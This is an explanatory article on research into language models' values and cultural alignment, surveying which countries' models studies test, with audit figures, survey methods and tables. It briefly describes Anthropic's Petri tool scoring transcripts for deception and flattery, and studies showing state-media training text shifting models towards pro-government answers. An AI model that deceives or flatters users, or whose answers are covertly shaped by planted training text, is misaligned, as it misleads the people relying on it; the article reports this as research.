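# Non-Western and regional language models in research on AI values and alignment

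## What it means to measure a language model's values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models. People ask them about subjects such as divorce, elections and God, and since the early 2020s researchers have been testing which moral, social and political positions the answers express. These tests, called value evaluations, are part of research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Cultural alignment is a narrower term for how closely a model's answers match those of a given population, such as adults in Egypt.

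Most published value evaluations cover models from a few developers, most of them American. Chinese models that anyone can download have become common in research, while Russian, Indian and Arab models remain rare. A general statement about what language models value may therefore describe only models from a few companies in one country.

Researchers in this field use "values" as shorthand for regularities in what a model writes under certain conditions. Measuring these regularities does not show whether anything inside the model resembles a conviction.

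### How a model comes by its dispositions

Developers train a model in two phases, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe in a review of psychological testing applied to language models. During pre-training the model processes an enormous body of text from books, articles and websites, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, usually billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) better. In symbols,

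$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. An answer can change because someone altered $\theta$ through training, or because someone altered the preceding text. It can also change by chance, since the program often draws the next token at random from the distribution instead of taking the likeliest one. Careful evaluators repeat each question for that reason.

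Pre-training strongly affects the values a model expresses. The Economist put survey questions to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie answered that God was extremely important and that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the Economist article at length.

A government can shape training text without building a model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. These made up 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese documents. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an American model, further on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model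 gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons with the original when both were questioned in Chinese. The share of state media can be much larger in smaller languages, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Models pick up this influence from text in the language, whoever develops them, and Waight and colleagues found signs of it in commercial models too. Their audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since rerun the test of memorised phrases, and newer models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates.

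In the second phase, post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant. Annotators write sample answers or choose between alternatives, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The developer's country can matter directly here, because the developer picks the annotators and has to obey the law where it operates. China, for example, has a national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025 and also covers pre-training. Developers may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes incitement to separatism and harm to the national image. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. For testing, the standard's reference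 method calls for at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, the latter on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs and history. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced.

Two more influences, system prompts and filters, act after training. A system prompt is text that the provider, or anyone who queries the model through an API (an interface for other programs), places before the user's message. It can set a tone, a role or a list of topics to avoid. Filters are separate from the model. The Chinese standard requires services to screen user input with keyword lists, classifiers and similar means, and its reference method sets a minimum of 10,000 keywords with weekly updates.

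Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that restrictions in a model's weights (its trained parameters) are present in every copy of the model. Restrictions in the serving software, such as filters, apply only to the provider's own service. Two researchers comparing countries may therefore get different answers under the same model name if one queries a Chinese company's API and the other runs the model on a university computer.

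### Three ways of testing

The simplest method reuses survey questions with fixed answers. The researcher gives the model a question and a scale, asks for only a number, and compares that number with people's answers. One variant, used for the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, needs no human survey. Researchers make each model choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, over thousands of pairs, and use the choices to rank them. Five of the six models tested come from American companies and the sixth from DeepSeek, in China.

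In an open-ended test, the model writes at length and a human or machine judge scores the text afterwards. CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, asked 27 models 150 questions about grief, relationships and other personal or ethical problems, and counted how often the answers invoked religion. The answers did so in 5 to 16 per cent of cases, according to The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, although people whom the group surveyed considered religious ideas relevant in 45 to 59 per cent. Unlike a rating scale, this kind of test can show what a model leaves out, but the score depends partly on what the judge counts as religious.

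Other researchers ask the model for practical help instead of its opinion and observe what it does. Liu and colleagues varied only the setting of a political request, placing it in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. Because each model is compared with itself, a model's general tendency to refuse does not distort the result. However, the results cannot be compared with human behavior, because the large value surveys do not record how often Americans or Egyptians would decline to help with the same request.

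### From an answer to a number

The World Values Survey (WVS) is one of two questionnaires that recur throughout this research. It began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and has since covered more than 120 societies, with a new wave about every five years. Interviewers question representative samples of adults and are instructed in the seventh-wave questionnaire to read each item exactly as written. In item Q57, respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" (coded 1) and a need to be very careful (coded 2), and the numbers are only labels. In item Q182, the numbers form a scale on which respondents rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

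In the American file of the World Values Survey (2024), 904 of the 2,596 respondents chose 10 on Q182, 443 chose 1 and 430 chose 5. Another 44 did not answer or did not know, and the file stores these replies as −2 and −1. The raw average is 6.50 without those codes and 6.35 if they are left in by mistake. Only 219 respondents chose 6 or 7, so neither average describes many Americans.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put the same item, and 18 others about whether an act is justifiable, to ten American and ten Chinese models. The system prompt told each model to answer with only a number from 1 to 10. Five models refused some items in all 20 attempts, and the study left them out of its main WVS comparison.

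The second instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2), with 36 items on six kinds of moral concern:

- Care: avoiding emotional or physical harm to others
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes
- Proportionality: rewards in line with merit
- Loyalty: cooperation with one's own group
- Authority: deference to legitimate leaders and defence of tradition
- Purity: avoidance of bodily and spiritual degradation

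One of the six Loyalty items is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The respondent rates it from 1, "does not describe me at all", to 5, "describes me extremely well". If a model outputs 4, its score on the item is 4.

Haslett and colleagues averaged 20 runs per item, which gave each model a list of 36 numbers to set beside the list from each human participant. Some people rate everything high, so the authors first standardised every list: from each rating they subtracted the list's own mean, then divided by its standard deviation. Ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3 and of 3, 2, 2, 1 become identical under this treatment. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists $u$ and $v$,

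$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

which is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite pattern. For standardised lists it equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. The measure picks up which concerns rank above which and throws away how strongly the respondent endorses them overall, so a fervent model and a lukewarm person can come out as a perfect match. Researchers also dispute whether such ratings predict what a model does in other settings.

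### Which models count as regional

A model's developer is the organisation that trained it, or the last to train it if there were several. A model's country is where its developer has its headquarters. A regional model is one whose developer is based outside the United States and Western Europe, or one that mainly serves the languages and users of one country or region. A model that an American company builds for Arabic speakers therefore counts as regional.

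The label "non-Western" also fits Korean, Japanese and Israeli developers loosely. They qualify by geography, but all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies. Adding only their models to a study broadens its geographic coverage more than its range of political systems.

Models built from other models are harder to assign to a country. Many developers start from a base model, an earlier model that someone else trained, often in another country. The South China Morning Post reported that Gloo, an American company with a mission to advance Christian values in AI, built its "values-aligned" models on DeepSeek. These models are American if classified by the developer's headquarters, but much of what they learned in pre-training came through a Chinese company. Training on another model's output can also pass on its influence, even if the two models share no weights. Haslett and colleagues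 note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with GPT models.

When a Chinese company makes a model for export, users abroad may run it from downloaded weights, without the filters on the company's domestic service. For a comparative study, it is therefore safer to record the company's headquarters, the base model and the place where the model runs separately than to label each model with a single country.

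### Whose models, which languages, whose values

Critics who say AI research is too Western may mean the models researchers test, the languages they test them in, or the people whose survey answers they compare the models' answers with. A study can address any two of these problems and still have the third.

A 2026 paper on moral stereotyping by Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, summarised in Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), covers languages and peoples better than most studies. Its human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers added 4,666 participants in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. However, every model that Dolan names came from OpenAI, Meta or Google. The task also differed from a plain value survey because the models had to guess how the average person in each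 country would answer, which tests knowledge of other people more than the model's own position. By contrast, half the models that Haslett and colleagues tested were Chinese, but they used only two languages and compared the answers with those of two nations.

Testing in more languages and comparing against more populations cannot make up for leaving out models from other developers. Asking GPT-4o a question in Arabic tests an American company's model in Arabic and leaves a model from Abu Dhabi untested.

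### The early finding of a Western lean

The debate took its vocabulary from psychology. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) objected that behavioural scientists made broad claims about human nature from samples drawn entirely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) raised the same objection against researchers who described language models as "human-like".

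"Which Humans?" put the World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 responses to each, and compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. The paper also measured how well GPT's answers tracked each nation's average answers. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, this similarity tended to fall as the distance grew (r = −.70).

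The populations nearest to GPT were Western, but they were not very near, because GPT lay outside the human range on two of the 20 main dimensions of variation. Saying that GPT answers like an American would therefore overstate the result. It is also unclear whether being Western is the relevant factor, since similarity to GPT correlated at .85 with national income per head, more closely than with cultural distance. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, later found that wealth was the strongest predictor and that models represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

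All of Atari and colleagues' evidence came from one American developer's models, which limits what it can explain. They thought training text was the most likely cause, since people in WEIRD societies write a disproportionate share of it, but they also mentioned the human feedback that companies use to make models inoffensive. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation because it reports an American lean in GPT-3, which predates extensive fine-tuning. But GPT-3 was also an OpenAI model. If the lean comes from web text, a model from Beijing or Moscow that learned from much the same text should share it, but such a model could well differ if the lean comes from choices made during post-training in California.

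Telling these apart requires a wider model panel, meaning the set of models that a study compares. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, widened the panel in 2025 by including Alibaba's Qwen and the multilingual BLOOM alongside two GPT models and Llama 3. But at the end of that year, Haslett and colleagues wrote that the evidence for a Western skew still came almost entirely from American-made models. The Chinese models they tested also leaned towards American answers on these two questionnaires, which counts against the idea that the lean is produced by American developers alone.

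## Counting whose models are studied

Half of the models that Haslett and colleagues tested were Chinese, which was unusual for a value evaluation. Showing how unusual takes two measures, because a study can include a region and still give it very little room. One measure is reach, the share of papers that run at least one model from a given developer $d$:

$$\text{reach}(d)=\frac{\text{papers that run at least one model from } d}{\text{all papers in the group}}$$

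One paper can report results for models from several developers, so the developers' reaches can add up to more than 100 per cent. The other measure, panel share, is the number of models from one region divided by the total number of models in a study. A study of nine American models and one Chinese model raises China's reach as much as a study of ten Chinese models does, but its Chinese panel share is 10 per cent.

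### An audit of 74,029 papers

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measures the reach of models in the ACL Anthology, the open archive of the main conferences and journals in computational linguistics. It identifies the models used in each of the 74,029 papers with usable text published from 2018 to June 2026.

The researchers extracted the model names with Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google. They gave it the text of each paper without the bibliography and told it to list every model the paper's authors had run, leaving out models they only cited. For each entry, Gemma had to copy a short passage containing the model's name. This yielded 689,588 mentions. The researchers then merged spelling variants and used fixed rules to sort the names into types, including open-weight models and closed models, which are available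 only as a service from the provider.

They checked 425 models extracted from 100 papers against the original PDFs and found an average accuracy of 94.6 per cent. They also repeated the extraction on the whole archive with Alibaba's Qwen, which agreed with the first extractor in 96.7 per cent of cases.

A total of 20,575 papers ran a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including nearly half of all papers published since 2023. Of these 20,575 papers, 95.4 per cent (19,619) used OpenAI's models, 23.3 per cent (4,793) used Google's and 16.4 per cent (3,383) used Anthropic's.

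All three companies are American, however. The 20,575 papers are those that used a model from at least one of them, so a paper whose only closed model came from Alibaba is excluded. Closed models from all other companies appear in 1,716 papers, led by Alibaba with 566 and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, with 397. If none of those 1,716 papers also used a model from the three large providers, there would be 22,291 closed-model papers, and 88.0 per cent of them would have used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's true share of all closed-model papers therefore lies between 88.0 and 95.4 per cent.

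The open-weight models are more mixed. The audit found them in 22,883 papers, and these are the five leading developers:

| Developer | Country | Papers | Reach among open-weight papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | United States | 15,126 | 66.1% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 8,788 | 38.4% |
| Mistral AI | France | 5,359 | 23.4% |
| Google (Gemma) | United States | 4,372 | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3,815 | 16.7% |

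The percentages add up to well over 100 because these papers ran 4.6 open-weight models on average. Adding Qwen's 38.4 per cent to DeepSeek's 16.7 would also count some papers twice, so between 38.4 and 55.1 per cent of the papers used a model from at least one of the two.

This pattern is not explained by American authors testing the models most readily available to them. When Dong and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors and their countries, China produced 8,306 papers between 2023 and 2026 and the United States 7,374. Closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appear in 55.5 per cent of the Chinese papers and 56.4 per cent of the American ones.

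### Limits of the audit

The audit covers every use of a model, whatever the purpose. Using GPT-4 to label newspaper articles counts the same as investigating its moral positions, so the 95.4 per cent figure does not measure OpenAI's share of value evaluations.

The difference matters because alignment researchers also use models as tools. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a program for testing model behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 held the test conversations, while Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored them. All four models are American. A paper that used this arrangement to test only Chinese models would still add to the reach of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

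The count may also have missed rare models. The manual check covered whether the extracted names were correct, not whether the extractor had missed any. After extraction, the researchers excluded any name that matched none of their rules, treating these one-off systems as noise. They had asked Gemma to extract models from any company and listed some well-known families as reminders, including several Chinese families and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, but none from Russia or India. A low count for either of those two countries could therefore reflect the method as well as the literature.

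The totals are also weighted towards older models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the most common closed models in the archive, with about 6,500 papers each. Of the papers that used models from the three large providers, 71.6 per cent relied on at least one version that its provider has since marked for retirement. A similar count restricted to 2026 could give different results, particularly for Qwen and DeepSeek.

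### A small census of value and alignment studies

Finding out which models researchers test for values requires reading each study's model list. The table below covers eight studies that each compare models from more than one developer, with all developers identifiable by name. Seven date from 2025 or 2026. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) has the widest geographical range.

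The sample is illustrative, so its percentages are not estimates for the whole field. It probably overstates how often regional models are studied, because a search for regional models more easily finds studies that compare countries. Five rows follow the studies' own lists or descriptions. The rows for Aksoy (2025) and Münker (2025) rely on the literature review by Haslett and colleagues, and the row for Zewail and colleagues relies on Dolan's summary of their work on moral stereotyping.

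The numbers are developers, so a study with three Claude models counts Anthropic once.

| Study | United States | China | Russia | India | Arab countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Haslett and colleagues | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic (Petri, 12 of 14 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
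| Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Münker | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aksoy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zewail and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

American developers appear in all eight studies and Chinese developers in six. Russian and Arab developers appear together in a single study, and no study includes an Indian developer. China's total of 16 entries overstates how well a typical study covers Chinese developers, because 11 of them come from the first two rows. The other four studies with Chinese models include one or two Chinese developers each.

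Buyl and colleagues, most of them at Ghent University in Belgium, tested 19 models. Six were American, four Chinese, three Russian and two French, and one each came from Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American models made up 32 per cent of the panel, which is very low for this kind of research. The Russian models were GigaChat from the bank Sberbank, YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex, and Vikhr. The researchers questioned the models in the six official languages of the United Nations, which include Russian and Arabic but not Hindi.

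Even in this panel, some regions are represented by very few models. The average for "Arabic Countries" covers only Jais, with 30 billion parameters, and Silma, with 9 billion. One of the two Llama models from Meta had 405 billion, so a difference between the Arab and American groups could partly reflect model size.

The same problem can affect Chinese models. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models against moral attitudes in 64 countries, as measured by the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey. Fifteen of the models were American, two were French, two were Chinese and one was Canadian. Both Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, had 7 billion parameters, while the American models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The study therefore provides little evidence about larger Chinese models.

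Audits of dangerous or dishonest behaviour have similar panels. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one model simulates users and software tools in conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception and flattery. The company tried it on 14 models in 111 scenarios. Its description of the results names 12 of the models: five Claude models, three GPT models, two Gemini models, Grok-4 and one Chinese model, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI. With only one Chinese model, it is impossible to tell whether an unusual score is typical of Chinese models, of Moonshot AI's models or only of that version of Kimi. The Center for AI Safety's values dashboard, where DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer, has the same limitation.

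Some studies summarise their panels without saying where the models come from. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' choices between outcomes form a consistent ranking, and they describe their panel as 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. Those categories don't show which countries the models come from, so the study is not in the table. Readers need the names of the models, as well as their number, to judge whether a panel is diverse.

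Haslett and colleagues list Baichuan2 under Baidu, whereas Buyl and colleagues treat Baichuan as a separate company. The table follows Buyl and colleagues, so it counts seven Chinese developers in Haslett's panel instead of six.

### Counting languages instead of developers

There is more research on which languages safety studies cover. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 for "safe" and "safety", and collected nearly 300 papers. They read and labelled the papers themselves, and excluded 28 per cent as unrelated to language model safety. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language.

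The yearly totals add up to 169 papers on English alone and 49 on other languages or several languages. The difference between the two groups grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, which Yong and colleagues describe as a widening gap. The English-only share hardly changed, though. It was six of seven papers in 2020, too few for a meaningful percentage, then 76 per cent in 2023 and 77 per cent in 2024. Both groups grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2024.

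About half of the English-only papers never mention which language they studied, while every paper on another language or on several languages does. Arabic, Chinese and Spanish mostly appear in studies of many languages, which leave little room for detail about any one language.

Test sets have a related problem. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions, 27 of them about safety. Only seven of the 27 safety sets focus on languages with scarce data or research resources, compared with nine of the ten sets that test general abilities. Mustafa and Wu included those ten for comparison, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it indicates that researchers can collect native-language material for such languages when they set out to.

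None of these figures measures which developers' models are studied. Yong and colleagues would count a paper that tests GPT-4 in Arabic and Hindi as multilingual, and one that tests YandexGPT only in English as English-only.

### Which open models people download

Leaving Chinese models out of research matters more because they are widely used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million.

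Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, about four-fifths. Chinese models were also the starting point for 70 per cent of the new derivative models uploaded in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models produced 72.7 per cent of the text generated by the leading open models in January 2026.

Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated software tests can fetch the same small model thousands of times, and a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this, but find that their other usage data follow the same trend. A later report, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), is consistent with that trend. In it, Alibaba put Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million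 for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The ratio between these figures is uncertain because the Qwen figure is Alibaba's own and covers a different period.

Of the two largest model families, Llama appears in 1.7 times as many ACL Anthology papers as Qwen, but Qwen had twice as many downloads as Llama by March 2026. Part of the difference is timing, since papers take months to appear and the archive includes the years when Llama led. The comparison excludes all closed services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so it does not show that Chinese models are more widely used overall.

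The download figures give no separate counts for the remaining regions. Lambert and Brand divide developers only into American, Chinese and European groups, and they place AI21 Labs, which Buyl and colleagues list as Israeli, in the American group. Their list of developers by region includes no Russian, Indian or Arab organisation.

### The gap region by region

Chinese open-weight models are now common in research. At least 38 per cent of the ACL Anthology papers that use open-weight models include a Chinese one, and some researchers have studied Chinese models in their own right. According to Haslett and colleagues, Huang and colleagues ran 14 of them on a values test in 2024 but did not examine whether a model's country of origin affects how closely it matches human populations. Far fewer papers cover the services that Chinese companies run themselves. Alibaba's open-weight models appear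 in 8,788 papers and its closed ones in 566. Since filters act on the provider's own service, most of this research examines models without the filters applied to the products that people in China use.

Russian models are so rare in the census that a single study determines whether they are covered at all. Few computational linguists publish from Russia either. Dong and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' countries and attributed 189 papers to Russia for 2023 to 2026, fewer than to Finland. Open-weight models appear in 59 per cent of Russia's papers, but those models may come from any country.

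India, by contrast, has many researchers but no models in the census. It received credit for 1,596 papers in the same period, more than any country except China, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Mustafa and Wu point to BharatBench, a test of general abilities in 22 Indian languages from the Indian developer Krutrim, and note that no safety test for these languages is on that scale. An Indian model could therefore be well tested for ability but have no published results on its values.

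Research covers Arabic more than it covers models from Arab developers. Arabic has a dedicated safety test, AraSafe, and is among the more frequently studied languages after English and Chinese. Jais and Silma are the only models from Arab developers in the census. The United Arab Emirates is nevertheless credited as a research location for 348 papers, almost twice as many as Russia.

Elsewhere, coverage does not follow how much research a country produces. South Korea and Japan are each credited with about 1,200 papers, but neither has a developer in the census, while Canada and Israel have one each. No African or Latin American developer appears in any of the eight studies.

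## Why studies keep testing the same developers

A study's model list does not show how researchers chose the models, so most of the evidence on why studies keep testing the same developers is indirect. It comes from patterns of model use, which fit some explanations better than others.

### Price and access

Querying one more model through an API costs very little. Haslett and colleagues needed 6,600 answers from each model because they ran 55 survey items 20 times in each of six combinations of language and assigned nationality. In a worked example, Dong and colleagues, who audited the ACL Anthology, price 45,000 short requests to GPT-4o at $11.25. At that price, adding another model to Haslett's design would cost about two dollars.

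Human scoring is more expensive. *Flames* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a Chinese test of 2,251 prompts. Human scoring cost about 2 yuan per response, so testing one more model on every prompt would add about 4,500 yuan. In *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), specialists in law, psychology and other fields scored answers from only one of the ten models because scoring all of them was too expensive. Such costs can explain why a study tests few models, but not why those models are American, since scoring an answer costs the same whichever model wrote it.

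Whether researchers can download a model seems to matter more. About 15 times as many ACL Anthology papers ran Alibaba's open-weight models as ran its closed ones. Both kinds come from the same company, so its nationality and reputation cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference may have other causes. Researchers can train open-weight models further, which gives them uses that closed models lack. The audit also identified closed Qwen models by words such as "Max" or "Turbo" in their names, so a paper that used a closed model but called it only "Qwen" was probably counted as using an open one.

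### What changed with Qwen and DeepSeek

Until recently, Haslett and colleagues write, the strongest models came almost exclusively from the United States. Researchers who wanted to test the best models therefore had good reason to choose American ones. That reason weakened in 2025. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, with data to December 2025, shows Chinese open models ahead of American open models on most benchmarks for over a year. It presents this lead as the main reason people adopt the Chinese models, and licences, model sizes and documentation as secondary reasons.

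According to Dong and colleagues, the share of papers using an open-weight model at the three main computational linguistics conferences rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 88 per cent in 2026. The share using a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic rose from 33 to 62 per cent in 2024 and has barely moved since.

Strong, free weights alone did not guarantee wide use. Three other Chinese companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, also released capable open models in 2025, but Interconnects found that they had only a tiny fraction of Qwen's downloads. Qwen's advantage was in small models. The five most downloaded Qwen3 models in December 2025 had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. These sizes suit laboratories, as the median open-weight model in the ACL Anthology has 8 billion. DeepSeek succeeded with very large models. Few universities can run those themselves, so companies that host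 them and charge per request probably helped them spread, though download counts cannot confirm this.

Chinese researchers probably don't account for all of Qwen's rise in the literature. China's share of the credit for papers using any open-weight model is equivalent to about 5,700 papers, well below the 8,788 that ran Qwen. The comparison is rough because the audit could not assign every author to a country.

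### Hardware, institutions and national wealth

Dong and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions use each type of model. The index is 0 if every publishing institution accounts for an equal share of the use and approaches 1 if one institution accounts for all of it. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to between 0.82 and 0.83 in 2026, and open models of up to 10 billion parameters reached the same range. For BERT-era models, the smaller language models that researchers used before chatbots, it has stayed near 0.81. This is a reasonable baseline because a few institutions publish much of the research anyway, and access to closed and small open models now adds little inequality to it. For models above 70 billion parameters, the index is still 0.90.

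The differences between countries are larger. The table gives the percentage of each country's papers from 2023 to 2026 that used each type of model. A paper can count in all three columns, and "closed" covers only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Country | Closed | Open-weight | BERT-era |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55.5 | 68.3 | 51.1 |
| United States | 56.4 | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 60.7 | 63.9 | 55.3 |
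| Saudi Arabia | 51.2 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Russia | 36.7 | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| India | 32.2 | 38.7 | 68.0 |
| Brazil | 29.0 | 23.4 | 50.5 |

In Russia, use of open-weight models exceeds use of closed models by 22 percentage points, compared with 13 in China. Restrictions on American services in Russia may be one reason, but the audit did not test this.

To relate model use to wealth, Dong and colleagues fitted a regression for each year and type of model:

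$$\log_{10}(\text{GDP per person}) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{u}{10} + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the percentage of a country's papers that use the type of model, so $10^{\beta}-1$ is the relative difference in GDP per person associated with 10 more percentage points of use. Across 59 countries in 2025, 10 points more open-weight use was associated with 31.6 per cent higher GDP per person, and 10 points more BERT-era use with 26.1 per cent lower. For closed models the figure was 14.2 per cent, with a margin of error that includes zero.

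Dong and colleagues conclude that closed models have the weakest link with wealth, which makes sense because an API requires no hardware. The 2024 results fit this conclusion less well, because the link was somewhat stronger for closed models (26.5 per cent) than for open ones (20.4 per cent). These are correlations between national averages, and they do not show whose models the researchers chose. They support the narrower point that researchers in poorer countries publish less work on the kind of model that can answer a value questionnaire.

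This may partly explain why India has many computational linguists but no developer in the census of value studies. It is unknown whether research funding also influences the choice of models. The audit has no data on this, but Dong and colleagues suggest that future work could trace grants and computing credits through papers' acknowledgements.

### Why open Russian and Indian models have not followed

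Russian developers have also released open weights. One of the largest releases is GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and an MIT licence that lets anyone use and modify it. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 702 gigabytes. Dong and colleagues ran their audit on a machine with four 141-gigabyte processors, or 564 gigabytes in total, which is too little to load them. The GigaChat team submitted results to MERA, a Russian benchmark, in March 2026, and MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) records that the team used 32 Nvidia H100 processors.

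A hosting company can remove that obstacle, but one informal comparison suggests that hosting is harder to get for GigaChat. In *iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, iva put 21 politically sensitive questions to an earlier GigaChat 3 model and to Qwen. iva reached Qwen through the API of the hosting company Together AI but took the harder route of self-hosting GigaChat, using the program vLLM. This single test cannot show that no company hosted GigaChat.

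Size explains only part of this, because small Russian models exist too. *SLAVA* (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in Russian. The team ran two small Russian models, Vikhr (7 billion parameters) and Saiga (built on Meta's Llama 3), on its own server in late 2024. Vikhr scored 11.1 out of 100, slightly below the 11.6 for random answers, and Saiga scored 17.4. Qwen2, with 72 billion parameters, came first with 52.4. The best Russian model, GigaChat Pro, scored 48.4 and was available only through an API.

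Qwen2 scored higher than GigaChat Pro when the researchers averaged results by question type, but lower when they averaged by subject or by political sensitivity. API filters may also have blocked up to 5 per cent of the questions to GigaChat and YandexGPT. Even so, a researcher who wanted an open model that worked well in Russian had little practical reason at the time to choose a Russian one.

The number of researchers in a model's home country also matters. India accounts for about 620 papers that use any open-weight model, and Russia for about 110. Even if all of these papers had used a domestic model, neither country's models would have come close to Qwen's 8,788. A model from a small research community needs users abroad to be used as widely, and Qwen attracted them with strong performance in many sizes.

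Open Russian models plausibly remained rare in studies because the small ones were weak, the strong one was hard to run, and Qwen already handled Russian, but this is an inference. Timing also contributes, since few papers using a model from March 2026 would have appeared by June, when the audit ended. There is less evidence for India. Indian researchers' lower use of open-weight models fits the pattern, but testing the explanation would require data on how Indian models perform and where they are hosted.

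### Earlier papers, reviewers and company audits

Researchers who reuse an earlier test often include the models it was first run on, because those results are already available for comparison. In a Russian study, *Культурный код искусственного интеллекта* ("The cultural code of artificial intelligence"), Didenko, Balakir and colleagues (2025) gave YandexGPT and GigaChat the 2,953 questions from a 2024 test and compared the results with existing ones for 16 American and Chinese models. Those 16 included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so some of the differences that the researchers attribute to national culture could come from comparing newer models with older ones.

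However, researchers across the field cannot value comparability very strongly. The share of main-conference papers using BERT-era models fell from 82 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2026. Researchers who drop familiar models that quickly could also replace American ones. Comparability may be a stronger reason to keep testing the same developer than the same model, if researchers replace each GPT model with the next.

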